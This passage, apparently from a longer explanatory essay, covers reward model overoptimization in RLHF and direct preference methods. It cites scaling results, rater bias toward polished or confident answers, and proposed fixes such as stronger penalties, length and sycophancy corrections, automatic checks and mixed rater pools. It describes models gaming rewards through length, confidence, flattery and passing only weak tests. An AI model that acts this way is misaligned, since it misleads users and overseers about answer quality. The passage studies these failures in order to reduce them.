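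*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar problem with tone. If the starting model tends to sound confident when it is right, the reward model will learn to reward confidence. This could happen even if the rater cares only about correctness.

The general problem is overoptimization, in which a model keeps gaining reward after its answers have stopped improving. Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to have humans label, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score typically rose and then fell.

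Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. When they generated several answers and kept the one a small model scored highest, the large model's score followed this curve:

score = d × (a − b × d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve, in which the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets. More labels and larger reward models improved the results.

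The experiment treats the large model's score as the truth. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore leaves out cases where human raters choose something that only appears to be what they want. If raters favor polished wrong answers, their approval may keep rising after correctness has begun to fall. A developer who stops training when human approval peaks will avoid overoptimization in Gao's sense but will not avoid the raters' bias.

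Collecting new labels during training has the same limitation. Raters can reject an absurdly long answer, which corrects the reward model's mistake about length. But if they keep liking polished answers, each new set of labels will repeat that preference.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for direct preference optimization and similar methods, which don't train one.

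Aouad and colleagues studied how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of labels. Ignoring constants, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the data's limit on that gain by only about 40%, so a developer with far more labels can move only a little further from the starting model before the extra distance stops helping. All three projects used AI models as the judges of quality, so they provide no estimate of how much human raters' biases grow.

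### What could keep the bias small

A stronger penalty is the simplest defense. In the calculation above, a 55% preference stays at 55% when t = 1 and the starting odds are even. But the penalty also limits improvements in substance. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier and didn't produce better answers at the same distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

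Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early can reduce the distortion but not remove it, because the ideal solution also carries over the starting model's preferences. They propose a different penalty that encourages varied answers, so that the trained model reproduces the reward model's preferences. In one test with Llama-2-7B, a measure of the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57.

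This method would keep a 55% preference for polish from growing but would not remove it. It doesn't necessarily prevent long answers either. In another test, answers averaged 131 tokens with the ordinary penalty and between 207 and 256 with the new one.

Developers can also correct the reward for length. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Even a successful correction would still let the model gain reward from confidence, lists or flattery.

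Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction for sycophancy. It subtracts just enough reward from answers that agree with a false belief to keep training from making them more common. This requires a program that reliably recognizes such answers, and training may favor answers that the program misclassifies.

Automatic checks are a better defense where they exist. A program that verifies a mathematical answer doesn't reward tone, and if it rewards a wrong answer, the cause is a flaw in the check rather than a rater's taste. Weak checks can still fail, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests.

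Automatic checks can also reduce variety. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for valid answers may give fewer and fewer different ones if the penalty is weak, though its answers don't become less correct. Advice and explanations still need human or AI judges, and an AI judge can pass on its own bias toward some style even when no human rater is involved.

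Mixing raters who work under different conditions may also help, because it dilutes a bias that only some of them have, and opposite biases can cancel out. If 10% of labels shift by 10 percentage points toward the polished answer, the average shifts by only one point. At t = 0.05, a model that would otherwise choose either answer equally often would then choose the polished one 69% of the time, compared with 99.97% if every label shifted.

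Mixing groups of raters dilutes a bias only if the groups judge the same kinds of prompts. If a vendor employed equal numbers of hurried generalists and unhurried specialists but sent the specialists only technical questions, the labels for everyday advice would come almost entirely from the generalists, and the specialists would not reduce the bias in those labels.
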